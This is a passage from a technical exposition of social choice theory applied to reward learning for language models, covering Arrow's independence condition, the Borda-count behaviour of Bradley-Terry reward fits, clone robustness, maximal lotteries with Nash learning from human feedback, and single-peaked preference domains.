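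Luce's condition describes how choices vary with the menu, whereas Arrow's restricts how a rule may combine many people's rankings. Reward learning can satisfy Luce's condition and violate Arrow's. If training reaches its optimum, the relative chances of responses A and B depend only on their base-model probabilities and their scores, as Luce's condition requires. But the developer fits those scores to the whole dataset, so comparisons with C can change how A and B rank, which Arrow's condition forbids. A developer who reads that Bradley-Terry "assumes independence" might wrongly conclude that the reward model meets Arrow's condition.

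### Why a Bradley-Terry fit ranks by Borda score

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model fitted in the standard way ranks responses as the Borda count would. Their proof assumes an idealised setting in which the developer has unlimited data, every pair of responses is equally likely to be compared, and the model can give each response any score.

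For a fixed prompt, let P(a ≻ b) be the share of annotators who prefer response a to response b. The Borda score B(a) is the sum of P(a ≻ b) over all other responses b, which equals the usual number of Borda points divided by the number of annotators. Let σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) be the logistic function. A short proof by Halpern and colleagues runs as follows.

1. The fit chooses scores r to minimise the loss

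$$L(r) = -\sum_{a \neq b} P(a \succ b)\,\log \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big)$$

2. At the minimum, a tiny change in any one score leaves the loss level. When r(a) changes, the pair a and b contributes σ(r(a) − r(b)) − P(a ≻ b) to the slope. This is the share of wins that the model predicts for a, minus the actual share.

3. These differences must add up to zero, so for every response a

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b) = B(a)$$

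The model may be wrong about every single pair, but it gets each response's total wins right.

4. Add one half to both sides, for a's comparison with itself. The left side is now f(r(a)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(b)) over all responses. The function f is the same for every response and always rises with t. A response therefore has a higher score exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

If one response wins every comparison, the loss has no minimum, because raising that response's score always reduces it further. Developers prevent this by adding a small penalty on large scores. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) showed that, with this penalty, a response's actual average win rate equals its predicted rate plus a constant times its score. This sum rises with the score, so ranking responses by score still gives the Borda ranking.

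The mathematics is much older than RLHF. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in step 3 to Ernst Zermelo, who used it in 1929 to rate players in tournaments. Zermelo and several later authors assumed that a Bradley-Terry model had generated the results. Anderson and colleagues stated the link with Borda in nearly its present form in 2009, and Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to RLHF.

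Siththaranjan and colleagues also checked the result in a simulation, with alternatives numbered from 0 to 1. Everyone valued an alternative below 0.8 at its own number, but half the population valued one above 0.8 at twice its number and the other half valued it at zero. Alternative 0.9 therefore has a higher average value than 0.7 but a lower Borda score, measured as an average win rate (0.5 compared with 0.8). The learned scores closely followed the Borda scores and departed from the average values. A Borda-style rule favours responses that most people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate. This suits a developer who wants a compromise, but critics complain that it rewards blandness. It can also lose a good deal of total welfare.

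Real reward models meet the theorem's assumptions only roughly. Developers seldom sample pairs uniformly, so the Borda score becomes an average against whatever responses the sampler tends to produce. A real model also can't score each response independently of the others, because the same parameters score all of them. As *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes, a reward that is linear in fixed features can't reproduce the Borda count, and such models can even violate the Pareto condition. The theorem is best taken as a description of the training objective's target.

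### A copy with a typo

Suppose three people prefer response A to response B and two prefer B to A, so A wins three to two. The developer then adds B2, a copy of B with a typo, which everyone ranks just below B. Three people now rank the responses A, B, B2, and two rank them B, B2, A.

| Response | Points from the three | Points from the two | Borda total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 7 |
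| B2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

B now wins, although nobody changed their mind about A and B. In a Bradley-Terry fit, adding B2 turns A's lead of 0.41 points over B into a deficit of about 0.30. The fitted model then predicts that 58% of people prefer B, although 60% actually prefer A. If the base model is equally likely to give each response and β is 10, adding the copy cuts A's share of the trained model's responses from 98% to about 5%.

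Arrow's condition strictly concerns changes in rankings, not added alternatives, but the same example violates it. If B2 is on the list from the start and everyone ranks it last, A has 8 points and B has 7. If the two people who favour B then move B2 above A, the totals become those in the table and B overtakes A.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same five rankings with colours. Three people rank blue first, then red, then green. The other two rank red first, then green, then blue. Red wins the Borda count, although a majority put blue first. This result has some merit, since red is nobody's last choice and the two people who put green above blue may really dislike blue. In the typo case, B2's position above A is no evidence that anyone dislikes A, because B2 is just a copy of B. But the two profiles are identical except for the labels, so a rule that uses only rankings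 can't pick red in one case and A in the other. To tell the cases apart, the developer has to know which responses resemble each other.

### Majority labels and single labels

If developers keep only the majority's choice on each pair, every share P(a ≻ b) becomes 0 or 1, and a response's Borda score becomes the number of majority contests it wins. Halpern and colleagues identify this as Copeland's rule. It always puts a Condorcet winner first, meaning a response that beats every other by majority, while the Borda count may not. In the typo example, A beats both other responses, so Copeland's rule puts it first.

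The drawback is that Copeland's rule ignores the size of a majority and still violates independence. In the profile ABC, BCA, CAB, each response wins one contest, so A and C tie. In the profile BAC, CAB, BCA, each annotator ranks A against C as before, but B wins two contests, C wins one and A wins none, so C ranks above A. Adding a copy of a response can also change the ranking. If the developer adds C2 to the cycle and everyone ranks it just below C, then B and C win two contests each, while A and C2 win one each. A drops from a three-way tie for first to a tie for last with the copy.

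Xiao and colleagues (2025) found conditions under which ordinary RLHF respects majorities. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), they assume that a single evaluator labels each comparison. RLHF then satisfies Condorcet consistency and pairwise majority consistency, which requires that whenever the pairwise majorities form a ranking, the rule outputs that ranking.

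When each pair has only one label, that label is the majority. If the labels contain no cycle, ranking by wins reproduces them. But the developer can't tell from one person's label what most people think. Suppose the developer draws a random annotator from the typo example for each of the three pairs. A wins both of its comparisons 36% of the time, B wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time, and the labels form a cycle in the remaining 24%. So A, the majority's favourite, comes first less often than B, even though the fitted ranking always matches the labels when they are consistent. A real reward model also pools labels on similar responses, which turns win shares of zero and one back into intermediate shares and probably brings the result closer to Borda's.

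### Reweighting by similarity

Voting theorists call a rule independent of clones if adding a copy of a candidate doesn't change the outcome. Procaccia and colleagues adapted this to reward models, where exact copies are easy to remove but paraphrases are not. Their condition, robustness to approximate clones, requires that for any tolerance δ there is a distance ε such that, when a developer adds a response within ε of an existing one, the two receive scores within δ of each other and no existing score changes by more than δ. They proved that the standard fit does not meet this condition.

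One remedy gives each response a weight equal to the share of all possible responses that lie closer to it than to any other candidate. For example, if the possible responses fill a square and the candidates sit at three of its corners, their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If the developer adds a fourth candidate close to the third, the third and fourth have a combined weight of 0.42, and the weights of the first two fall to 0.34 and 0.24. The developer then multiplies each comparison's term in the loss by the weights of both responses. The resulting model ranks responses by their weighted average win rate, so several paraphrases of a response together count for roughly as much as one response.

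Suppose five annotators rank three responses ABC and two rank them BCA. The Borda totals are 10 for A, 9 for B and 2 for C. Now add C2, a paraphrase so close to C that people choose between the two at random. Five annotators prefer A to C2 and all seven prefer B to C2, so A's total rises to 15 and B's to 16. Duplicating a poor response has changed the winner from A to B. If C and C2 instead split C's original weight equally, so that beating either one earns half a point rather than a full point, A wins again.

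The method does not reliably fix the typo example. Suppose A has half the weight and B and B2 have a quarter each. If a response's comparison with itself counts as half a win, B's weighted win rate is 0.575 and A's is 0.55, so B still wins. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem assumes that people choose almost at random between nearly identical responses, and an annotator who spots the typo will pick the clean copy every time.

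The theorem also assumes plenty of comparisons for every pair, but in practice each sampled response may appear in only one comparison. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses first. They tested the method on a single prompt, "Describe Paris". OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini wrote the answers and played three types of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The standard fit scored romance highest on the original dataset and art highest once the dataset included near-copies. The weighted fit's scores hardly changed. This shows that the problem can occur with real text, but the annotators were simulated, and Procaccia and colleagues make no claim about how common near-copies are in developers' datasets.

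Someone also has to decide what counts as similar. The Paris test used the distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent texts. Halpern and colleagues note that the guarantee holds only relative to the chosen embedding, distance measure and space of possible responses. "Take two tablets a day" and "take twelve tablets a day" differ by one word and may lie close together in an embedding. If so, the weighting would treat them as near-copies, even though annotators would disagree sharply about which to give a patient.

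Even with these limits, robustness to copies is probably the part of independence most worth keeping in reward learning. A weighted fit still violates Arrow's condition, because C can affect the order of A and B, but it limits the influence of how many times C appears.

### Counting the alternatives in between

The economist Eric Maskin thinks independence is too strict because it discards evidence of how strongly people feel. In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Journal of Political Economy, 2025), he defends a modified version. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) explains that the collective ranking of A and C may then depend on both who prefers which and how many alternatives each person ranks between them. If one person ranks six alternatives between A and C and another ranks none, Maskin takes the first person's preference to be stronger.

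The Borda count satisfies modified independence. A person who ranks A above C with k alternatives in between adds k + 1 points to A's lead over C, so the lead depends only on the information the condition permits. Arrow's proof fails at the spread step, which moves B between A and C in some people's rankings. Under modified independence, the result for A and C after this move need not carry over to the original profile.

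Maskin also argues that his condition, modified independence, leads only to the Borda count if the rule also treats people alike, treats alternatives alike and responds to added support. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) proves that with more than three candidates and a finite number of voters, the Borda count is the only such rule that also meets the Pareto condition. With exactly three candidates, however, Gendler constructed rules that meet modified independence and other sensible requirements but are far from Borda's. A developer whose annotators rank three responses at a time therefore can't justify Borda by Maskin's condition alone.

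A more serious objection for AI is that the number of alternatives someone ranks between two others measures how strongly they prefer one to the other only if the alternatives are evenly spaced in value. In the typo example, the two people who favour B rank one response between B and A, but that response is a copy of B. If an annotator ranks the responses A, B, C and thinks only C is dangerous, she cares about the gap between B and C, but no response lies between them.

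Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that a response's Borda score is the average, over people, of its percentile among the candidates. If someone ranks A above 80% of the candidates, A scores 0.8 for that person, regardless of the distances between them. The percentile is informative when the candidates are a fair sample of what the model could have produced, but it can be badly misleading when the sampler returns forty versions of the same refusal. The weighting proposed by Procaccia and colleagues partly addresses this problem by measuring the gap between two responses by how much of the space of possible responses lies between them. Someone who accepts Maskin's argument therefore has a reason to prefer the weighted fit to the ordinary one.

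### Weak independence and the fruit example

The economist Marc Fleurbaey wants to relax independence for the sake of fairness. In an example he published in 2007, allocation S gives Ann ten apples and two oranges, and Bob three apples and eleven oranges. Allocation T moves one apple and one orange from Bob to Ann. Both people always want more fruit for themselves, so Ann prefers T and Bob prefers S.

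A planner might choose between S and T by checking which is free of envy, meaning that neither person would rather have the other's basket. If Ann and Bob each find the two baskets in S equally good, and agree that Bob has the worse basket in T, then only S is free of envy and the planner ranks it higher. If they instead find the two baskets in T equally good, and agree that Ann has the worse basket in S, the planner ranks T higher. In both cases Ann prefers T to S and Bob prefers S to T, so independence requires the same collective ranking. A planner who cares about envy has to violate independence, because envy depends on how people rank a third allocation in which they swap baskets.

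Fleurbaey replaces independence with weak independence, which he credits to Hansson and to Elisha Pazner. Under this condition, the collective ranking of S and T may depend on how people rank the two and on which other alternatives each person finds exactly as good as S or T. In the first case, both Ann and Bob are indifferent between S and the allocation that swaps its baskets. The rule may use this fact, which is enough to show that S is free of envy. Fleurbaey describes rules that satisfy weak independence and the rest of Arrow's conditions.

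For reward learning, however, weak independence offers almost nothing. If annotators must always pick a winner, their rankings contain no ties. Weak independence then permits only the information that Arrow's condition permits, and Arrow's theorem holds for rankings without ties. The fairness argument doesn't carry over either, because a chatbot's answer doesn't give each annotator a basket that he could swap with somebody else's. It fits better where an AI system divides something up, such as a fixed budget of computing time between several teams. The developer could then ask each team which other divisions it would find just as good, which annotators comparing two responses never have to say.

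## Can lotteries replace a single collective ranking?

Arrow's social ordering condition requires a rule to rank all the alternatives without cycles. Arrow at first argued that a collective choice should be rational in the same sense as one person's choice. The economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 that a group is not a person and need not be as consistent as one. If Buchanan is right, a rule could accept a Condorcet cycle, as long as it still offers some way to choose. A lottery offers one, but it also gives up a single fixed winner. The rule assigns a probability to each response, and the model gives each response with that probability.

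### Weakening transitivity alone

Arrow later defended the collective ranking as a way to stop the order of comparisons from affecting the choice. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Charles Plott showed in 1973 that transitive strict preferences are enough for this, even if ties are intransitive. But Gibbard found that the rules this allows give every member of some fixed group a veto.

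Others went further and required only that collective preferences have no cycles. Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, review this work and find that the rules that meet this requirement either contain weaker kinds of dictatorship or violate other conditions that are hard to give up. They quote Sen's conclusion that arbitrary power "lingers in one form or another" as long as collective preferences must have some regularity.

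Cycles are banned because a cycle among separate alternatives can leave no best one. Hugo Sonnenschein proved in 1971 that if people can also choose mixtures of the alternatives, some mixture is at least as good as every other, even when preferences cycle, provided that they are continuous and convex. Continuous means that a tiny change in a mixture does not undo a strict preference. Convex means, roughly, that if two options are both better than a third, so is any mixture of the two.

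### Maximal lotteries

Germain Kreweras proposed maximal lotteries in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed the theory in 1984. These lotteries start from majority margins, where the margin M(a, b) is the share of people who prefer a to b minus the share who prefer b to a.

Suppose a developer asks a separate group of annotators about each pair of responses. 60% prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 80% prefer C to A. The margins of the row response over the column response are:

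| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| B | −0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0 |

Now treat the table as a game in which two players each name a response and the first player wins the margin from the second. As in rock, paper, scissors, anyone who always names the same response will lose to an opponent who notices, so a careful player randomises. A lottery p is maximal if it does not lose on average to any lottery q:

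$$\sum_{a,b} p(a)\,M(a,b)\,q(b) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every lottery } q$$

This makes p a maximin strategy, meaning its worst-case result is as good as possible. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a strategy exists, and linear programming can find one.

In the example, the maximal lottery gives A a probability of 1/3, B 1/2 and C 1/6. It is enough to check it against each single response, because its margin against a mixture is an average of these:

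- Against A: 1/2 × (−0.2) + 1/6 × 0.6 = 0
- Against B: 1/3 × 0.2 + 1/6 × (−0.4) = 0
- Against C: 1/3 × (−0.6) + 1/2 × 0.4 = 0

In a three-way cycle, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, here 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2. (If the same people ranked all three responses consistently, the margins around the cycle could add up to at most 1. Halving these margins satisfies that limit without changing the lottery.) For the original three annotators, the margins are equal, so each response gets probability 1/3. A Condorcet winner gets probability 1, so in the typo example A wins whether or not the developer adds the copy of B.

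A lottery's probabilities can't be read as a ranking. The lottery in the example picks A twice as often as C, although 80% of annotators prefer C to A. C's probability is low because C loses to B, which the lottery picks half the time. If the developer withdraws B, C's probability rises from 1/6 to 1. The lottery also doesn't make the result independent of the order of comparisons, which Arrow wanted from a ranking. A developer who narrows down the options in stages can still get a different result for each order, so all the responses have to enter the game at once.

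### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replaced the reward model with a preference model. It takes a prompt and two responses, and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first, so it can represent a cycle. Training then looks for the policy that does best against its toughest opponent:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

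Here P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a person prefers a response from π to one from π′. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, so neither player can gain by changing policy while the other's policy stays fixed.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, by Roberto-Rafael Maura-Rivero and colleagues, proves that this equilibrium is a maximal lottery. The proof assumes that people who are indifferent between two responses pick one by coin toss. Halpern and colleagues state this result only for one prompt at a time, with finitely many responses and no penalty for diverging from the base model.

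In practice there is such a penalty, and both players pay it:

$$P_\tau(\pi \succ \pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

Munos and colleagues proved that this game has exactly one equilibrium. At that equilibrium, each response's probability is its base-model probability multiplied by e^(w/τ) and then rescaled, where w is how often the response beats the policy's own outputs. Standard RLHF has the same form but replaces w with a score that reflects how often the response beat the outputs of the developer's sampler. Nash learning therefore removes the sampler's influence on the target, at least if the preference model is accurate.

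The simplest way to train is self-play, in which the model produces two responses and training reinforces the one that the preference model favours. With cyclic preferences, this process can cycle too. If C beats A, B beats C and A beats B, training can shift a policy that mostly gives A towards C, then B, then back to A. The average of all past policies converges, but using it requires storing many copies of a language model, which takes a lot of memory.

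Munos and colleagues instead play the current policy against a blend of itself and the base model. They proved that after T steps, the latest policy is within a KL distance of 8/(τ²(T + 1)) of the equilibrium. The proof assumes that training can set each response's probability separately, which is not true of a neural network. The bound is also loose when the penalty τ is small. It is about 12.5 at τ = 0.008 and 10,000 steps, the values in their own experiment.

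### What the experiments measured

Munos and colleagues tested the method on summaries of online posts. They trained the preference model on 92,820 human comparisons, and it matched held-out human judgments about 78% of the time, compared with 76% for a reward model of the same size. They then trained policies against different opponents and used Google's PaLM 2 model to compare each one with an RLHF policy, with 2,000 samples per comparison.

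| Weight of the base model in the opponent | Win rate against RLHF |
|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% |
| 1 (base model only) | 14.8% |

The margin of error is about 2.3 percentage points. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) cites the 59.8% figure, but that figure comes from the best of many variants, and plain self-play did no better than RLHF. Munos and colleagues say they did not set out to show that one method is superior. They used one set of training parameters for all the Nash methods, and some results differ from those in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), which tuned each method separately. More importantly for Arrow's problem, an overall win rate measures how good the summaries are, not how the method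 treats people who disagree.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues studied disagreement directly, on a much simpler task. They trained Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to name a favourite colour out of red, blue and green, using 2,048 simulated comparisons per run. In the five-person profile where a majority ranks blue first but red wins the Borda count, RLHF gave red almost every time and self-play gave blue. When they removed green, both methods gave blue. In a three-way cycle, self-play gave each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF always gave green.

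The annotators' preferences didn't favour green, but a finite sample leaves one colour's score slightly ahead, and heavy optimisation turns that small lead into a strong bias in the model's answers. These results confirm that self-play can find the maximal lottery when there are three one-word answers, but not that it can do so for long responses, where the model will never encounter most of the alternatives.

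### When Arrow's conditions become compatible

Brandl and Brandt's theorem supports a narrower claim than the one Maura-Rivero and colleagues base on it, that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule that satisfies Arrow's conditions.

In Brandl and Brandt's framework, people have preferences over lotteries as well as over the alternatives. Collective preferences must be continuous, convex and symmetric (a technical condition on ties), but they may cycle. Independence requires the collective preference among lotteries over a subset of the alternatives to depend only on how people rank those lotteries. The framework also requires anonymity, which is a stronger condition than ruling out a dictator.

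They prove two things about domains that are rich enough to include, among other things, every ranking of up to five alternatives:

- With at least four alternatives, an anonymous rule can satisfy the Pareto condition and independence only if everyone has "pairwise comparison" preferences. Someone with such preferences favours lottery p over q when a draw from p is more likely to beat a draw from q than to lose to it.
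- With at least five alternatives, exactly one anonymous rule then works. It prefers p to q when p has a positive expected majority margin over q, so its best lotteries are the maximal lotteries.

People may therefore rank the alternatives however they like, and the restriction is on how they compare lotteries. The independence condition is also limited, because it covers only sets made up of all the lotteries over some subset of alternatives. Brandl and Brandt note that the impossibility would return if the condition covered every convex set of lotteries.

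Pairwise comparison preferences don't reflect how much is at stake. An annotator who thinks A is excellent, B adequate and C dangerous would have to prefer a 51% chance of A and a 49% chance of C to B for certain. Her preferences among lotteries could also form a cycle. Brandl and Brandt cite experiments, including a large 2018 study by David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna, in which people's choices between lotteries did form such cycles. These experiments are some evidence of how people gamble, but a poor reason to assume that people want a medical chatbot to gamble the same way.

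If people judge lotteries by expected utility, the impossibility returns unless each person sorts the alternatives into only two grades. For example, a maximal lottery can go against a unanimous preference. Suppose three annotators rank four responses ABDC, BCDA and CADB. A, B and C form a cycle and each beats D by two to one, so the maximal lottery picks A, B and C with probability one third each and never picks D. If each annotator thinks her last choice dangerous and D acceptable, all three may prefer D for certain to a one-in-three chance of a response they think dangerous. Filtering out dangerous responses doesn't solve this, because the annotators disagree about which ones are dangerous.

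This is the most serious objection to maximal lotteries as a way around Arrow's theorem. A developer can still use them because they respect majorities, but can't claim that they satisfy the Pareto condition for people who care about the size of a risk.

### Should chance settle a disputed question?

Under a lottery, two users who ask the same question may get opposite answers by chance. If the request is legal but distasteful, the model may help one person and refuse another. Users can also raise their chances of getting an unlikely answer by asking repeatedly. In the first example, C has a probability of only 1/6, but someone who asks ten times has an 84% chance of seeing it at least once.

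Lotteries suit language models, which already choose their words partly at random. When majority preferences form a cycle, any fixed answer overrides some majority. Lotteries are also more stable than fixed answers. Suppose 34% of annotators rank the responses ABC, 33% BCA and 33% CAB. The Borda count puts A slightly ahead, so a fully optimised RLHF policy always gives A. If 1% of annotators switch from ABC to BCA, it always gives B. The maximal lottery's probabilities for A, B and C only move from 34%, 32% and 34% to 34%, 34% and 32%. Munos and colleagues make the same argument with a similar example.

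A mixture does not always involve chance. Brandl and Brandt imagine 100 delegates with cyclic majorities over four budget proposals. Their rule gives three of the proposals weights of 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, and the delegates can average those budgets in these proportions. An AI system that divides computing time could average proposed allocations in the same way. But if the alternatives are whole policies for a chatbot, and a developer draws one by lot and keeps it for a year, the losing side gets nothing.

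A lottery also doesn't give each group its fair share. In Mishra's example, B has the most first places, yet the maximal lottery gives A 50%, B 40% and C 10%. Exact copies of a response do no harm, but Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies can shift the probabilities, however close they are to the original.

### When a narrow majority takes everything

If 51% of people prefer A to every other response, the maximal lottery always gives A. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved that, without a penalty and if there are no ties, Nash learning mixes responses only when there is no Condorcet winner, and that it then mixes at least three.

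They argue that Condorcet winners are rare. In their model, each annotator builds a ranking at random, picking one response after another according to fixed weights. With three annotators, the chance of a Condorcet winner among n responses shrinks roughly as 1/√n, and with more annotators the rate approaches 1/n. This rarity is reassuring only if real rankings are as haphazard as the model's. When most people agree that one answer is clear and correct and the others are not, that answer is a Condorcet winner however many responses the developer adds.

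The penalty softens the outcome, though not in a principled way. Suppose the base model gives two responses, A and B, equally often, and τ = 0.008. The trained model then gives A 78% of the time if a 51% majority prefers it, and practically always if the majority is 60%. How often the model gives the minority's preferred response depends on τ, which developers choose for other reasons, such as keeping the text fluent.

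With only two responses, standard RLHF treats a minority no better than maximal lotteries do. According to Halpern and colleagues, maximal lotteries also keep the worst-case loss of total utility as low as anonymous pairwise comparisons allow, under a particular model of how people choose. But they use only majority margins, so they give the same result whether the minority mildly prefers B or would be badly hurt by A.

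## When do restricted preferences make majority rule consistent?

Unlike a lottery, majority rule on every pair can give a developer a collective ranking, provided the developer knows that people's rankings never combine into a Condorcet cycle. Assuming this means dropping unrestricted domain. The economist Duncan Black published the best-known restriction in 1948, two years before Arrow's theorem.

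### Single-peaked preferences

Suppose five people say how cautious an assistant should be with questions about medicines. The scale runs from level 1, where it answers everything, to level 5, where it always refers the user to a doctor. Preferences are single-peaked if each person has an ideal level and likes levels less as they get further from it in either direction. Someone whose ideal is 3 must prefer 4 to 5 and 2 to 1, but may rank 2 and 4 in either order.

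Equivalently, for any three levels, nobody ranks the middle one below the other two. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022) show in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* that with m alternatives on a fixed scale, 2^(m−1) rankings meet this condition. For five levels, that is 16 of the 120 possible rankings.

Single-peakedness excludes some reasonable preferences. Someone may think a vague half-answer is worse than either a full answer or a refusal, and so rank the levels 5, 1, 3 from best to worst. If two others rank them 1, 3, 5 and 3, 5, 1, the three rankings form a Condorcet cycle. In any such cycle, each alternative is ranked last by someone. Whichever alternative is placed in the middle of the scale, the ranking that puts it last is not single-peaked, so no scale can make all three rankings single-peaked.

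The five people in the example do have single-peaked preferences:

| Person | Levels from best to worst |
|---|---|
| Ana | 1 2 3 4 5 |
| Ben | 2 3 4 5 1 |
| Cleo | 3 2 1 4 5 |
| Dev | 4 3 5 2 1 |
| Eve | 5 4 3 2 1 |

Black showed that with an odd number of people, the median person's ideal beats every other level by majority. Here the median person is Cleo, whose ideal is 3, with two people on each side of her. Ana, Ben and Cleo have ideals at 3 or below, so they prefer 3 to any higher level. Cleo, Dev and Eve have ideals at 3 or above, so they prefer 3 to any lower level. In general, the median person and everyone on one side of her form a majority.

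Repeating this step gives the rest of the ranking. If the developer removes level 3, preferences over the remaining levels are still single-peaked, and people's favourites are now 1, 2, 2, 4 and 5. The median is 2, so level 2 beats every other remaining level. Removing 2 makes the favourites 1, 4, 1, 4 and 5, with a median of 4. Removing 4 makes them 1, 5, 1, 5 and 5, with a median of 5. The collective ranking is therefore 3, 2, 4, 5, 1, which none of the five people holds. Each level beats all those below it, so there can be no cycle.

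The median ideal wins, not the average, so people gain little by exaggerating under this rule. If Dev's ideal moved from 4 to 5, for example, level 3 would still win.

### Why Arrow's other conditions hold

Majority rule gives a ranking on this domain, so it meets the social ordering condition. It meets independence because it orders two levels using only people's rankings of those two, and it meets the Pareto condition because a unanimous group is a majority. Non-dictatorship requires some variety in the domain, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, because each person must lose a comparison in at least one profile. Including every single-peaked profile on the scale is enough to ensure this.

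Arrow's proof fails at the spread step, which turns a group's power over one pair into power over all pairs. Suppose a group can put caution level 2 above level 3 when everyone else disagrees. *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains* (Le Breton and Weymark, 2002) reports a finding by Lars Ehlers and Ton Storcken that this group can then also put 2 above 4, 3 above 4, and so on up the scale. But it can't necessarily put 3 above 2, which would increase caution, because that part of the proof needs people who rank the middle of three levels last, and the restriction excludes them.

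### Even numbers and phantom voters

Suppose Eve leaves. Level 1 then ties with level 4, two votes to two, and also with level 5. But all four remaining people prefer 4 to 5, so ties are not transitive and majority rule no longer gives a ranking.

Transitivity fails only when ties are involved. Elkind and colleagues show that strict majority preferences remain transitive, and that no level beats any level between the two middle ideals. In this example, the levels between them are 2 and 3, so a developer who needs only a winner could pick either.

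To get a full ranking, the developer can add a phantom voter, a device the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1980. The phantom is a fixed ranking, single-peaked on the same scale, that he counts along with the real ones. The total is then odd, so Black's result applies. Independence still holds because the phantom never changes, and the Pareto condition still holds because real people outnumber the phantom.

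When four people submit rankings without ties, any majority among them leads by at least two votes, so one phantom can only break two-two splits. If the phantom ranks the levels 3, 4, 5, 2, 1, the collective ranking is 3, 2, 4, 5, 1, as it was with Eve. If it ranks them 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, the collective ranking is 2, 3, 1, 4, 5. The choice of phantom can therefore decide the winner, and the developer has to make it before seeing the labels.

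A developer could also use phantoms to require more than a bare majority. Suppose he adds two phantoms to the original five people, and both rank the levels 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. A lower level needs four of the seven votes to beat a higher one, and both phantoms oppose it, so four of the five people must prefer it. The winner moves from level 3 to level 4. This rule treats all five people alike but favours caution. Le Breton and Weymark show that the method works for any number of people with one fewer phantom than there are people.

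### Wider families

Preferences are single-crossing if we can arrange the people, rather than the alternatives, in a suitable line. For every pair of alternatives, everyone who prefers one must be to the left of everyone who prefers the other. Economists often assume this for taxes, with people ordered by income, so that if someone prefers the higher of two tax rates, everyone poorer does too.

The five people's preferences in the example are not single-crossing. In the order Ana to Eve, Ben prefers level 4 to level 1, while Ana and Cleo on either side of him prefer 1, and no other order works for every pair of levels. If Ben instead ranked the levels 2, 3, 1, 4, 5, the order would work, and the majority ranking would be the same as Cleo's. When preferences are single-crossing and the number of people is odd, the majority ranking is always the median person's, because for any two options,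 everyone on at least one side of her agrees with her. She is not a dictator, because a different profile can have a different median person.

This condition may suit language models better when the responses have no natural order but the annotators do, for instance by their tolerance for risk.

The economist Gabrielle Demange generalised single-peakedness to trees in 1982. The alternatives are arranged on a branching network, and each person likes them less the further they lie along any path from her favourite. When three alternatives lie on one path, nobody can rank the middle one last, but alternatives on separate branches can be ranked in any order. Suppose a chatbot has a plain style and three elaborate ones, A, B and C, that each branch off from it. Three annotators all put the plain style first and rank the others ABC, BCA and CAB. The plain style wins every majority comparison, but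 the other three form a cycle beneath it.

With an odd number of people, a tree therefore guarantees a majority winner but not a ranking. Demange proved that only a tree without branches guarantees a ranking. If the developer withdraws the plain style, there is no longer a majority winner either.

Amartya Sen's value restriction, from 1966, is a broader condition. It requires that any three alternatives include one that nobody ranks first of the three, one that nobody ranks second, or one that nobody ranks last. Single-peaked preferences satisfy it because nobody ranks the middle alternative last, and single-crossing preferences satisfy it too. When rankings have no ties, value restriction rules out only cases where three people's rankings of some three alternatives form a Condorcet cycle. If the number of people is also odd, value restriction guarantees that majority rule gives a ranking.

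No limit on which rankings may occur that is weaker than value restriction can guarantee consistent majority rule. If a developer allows three rankings that form a cycle, three people might hold one each, and the majority preference would then be cyclic. But value restriction ignores how many people hold each ranking. Suppose 999 annotators rank three responses ABC, one ranks them BCA and one ranks them CAB. This profile violates value restriction, but the majority ranking is still ABC. On a large panel, a few unusual rankings can violate the condition, while a cycle requires many more.

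### Cycles in two dimensions

People often care about more than one thing. Suppose three people judge policies for an assistant by how cautious and how blunt they make it, each on a scale from 0 to 4. Each person prefers whichever policy is closer to her ideal. This is the natural way to extend single-peaked preferences to two dimensions. The table gives the distance from each person's ideal to three policies, with coordinates written as (caution, bluntness).

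| Person and ideal | X (1, 1) | Y (2, 2) | Z (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farah (0, 0) | 1.4 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Gil (4, 0) | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Hana (0, 4) | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |

Gil and Hana prefer Y to X, Farah and Gil prefer Z to Y, and Farah and Hana prefer X to Z. Majority rule therefore produces a cycle again, even though all three agree on what the dimensions are and have simple preferences about them.

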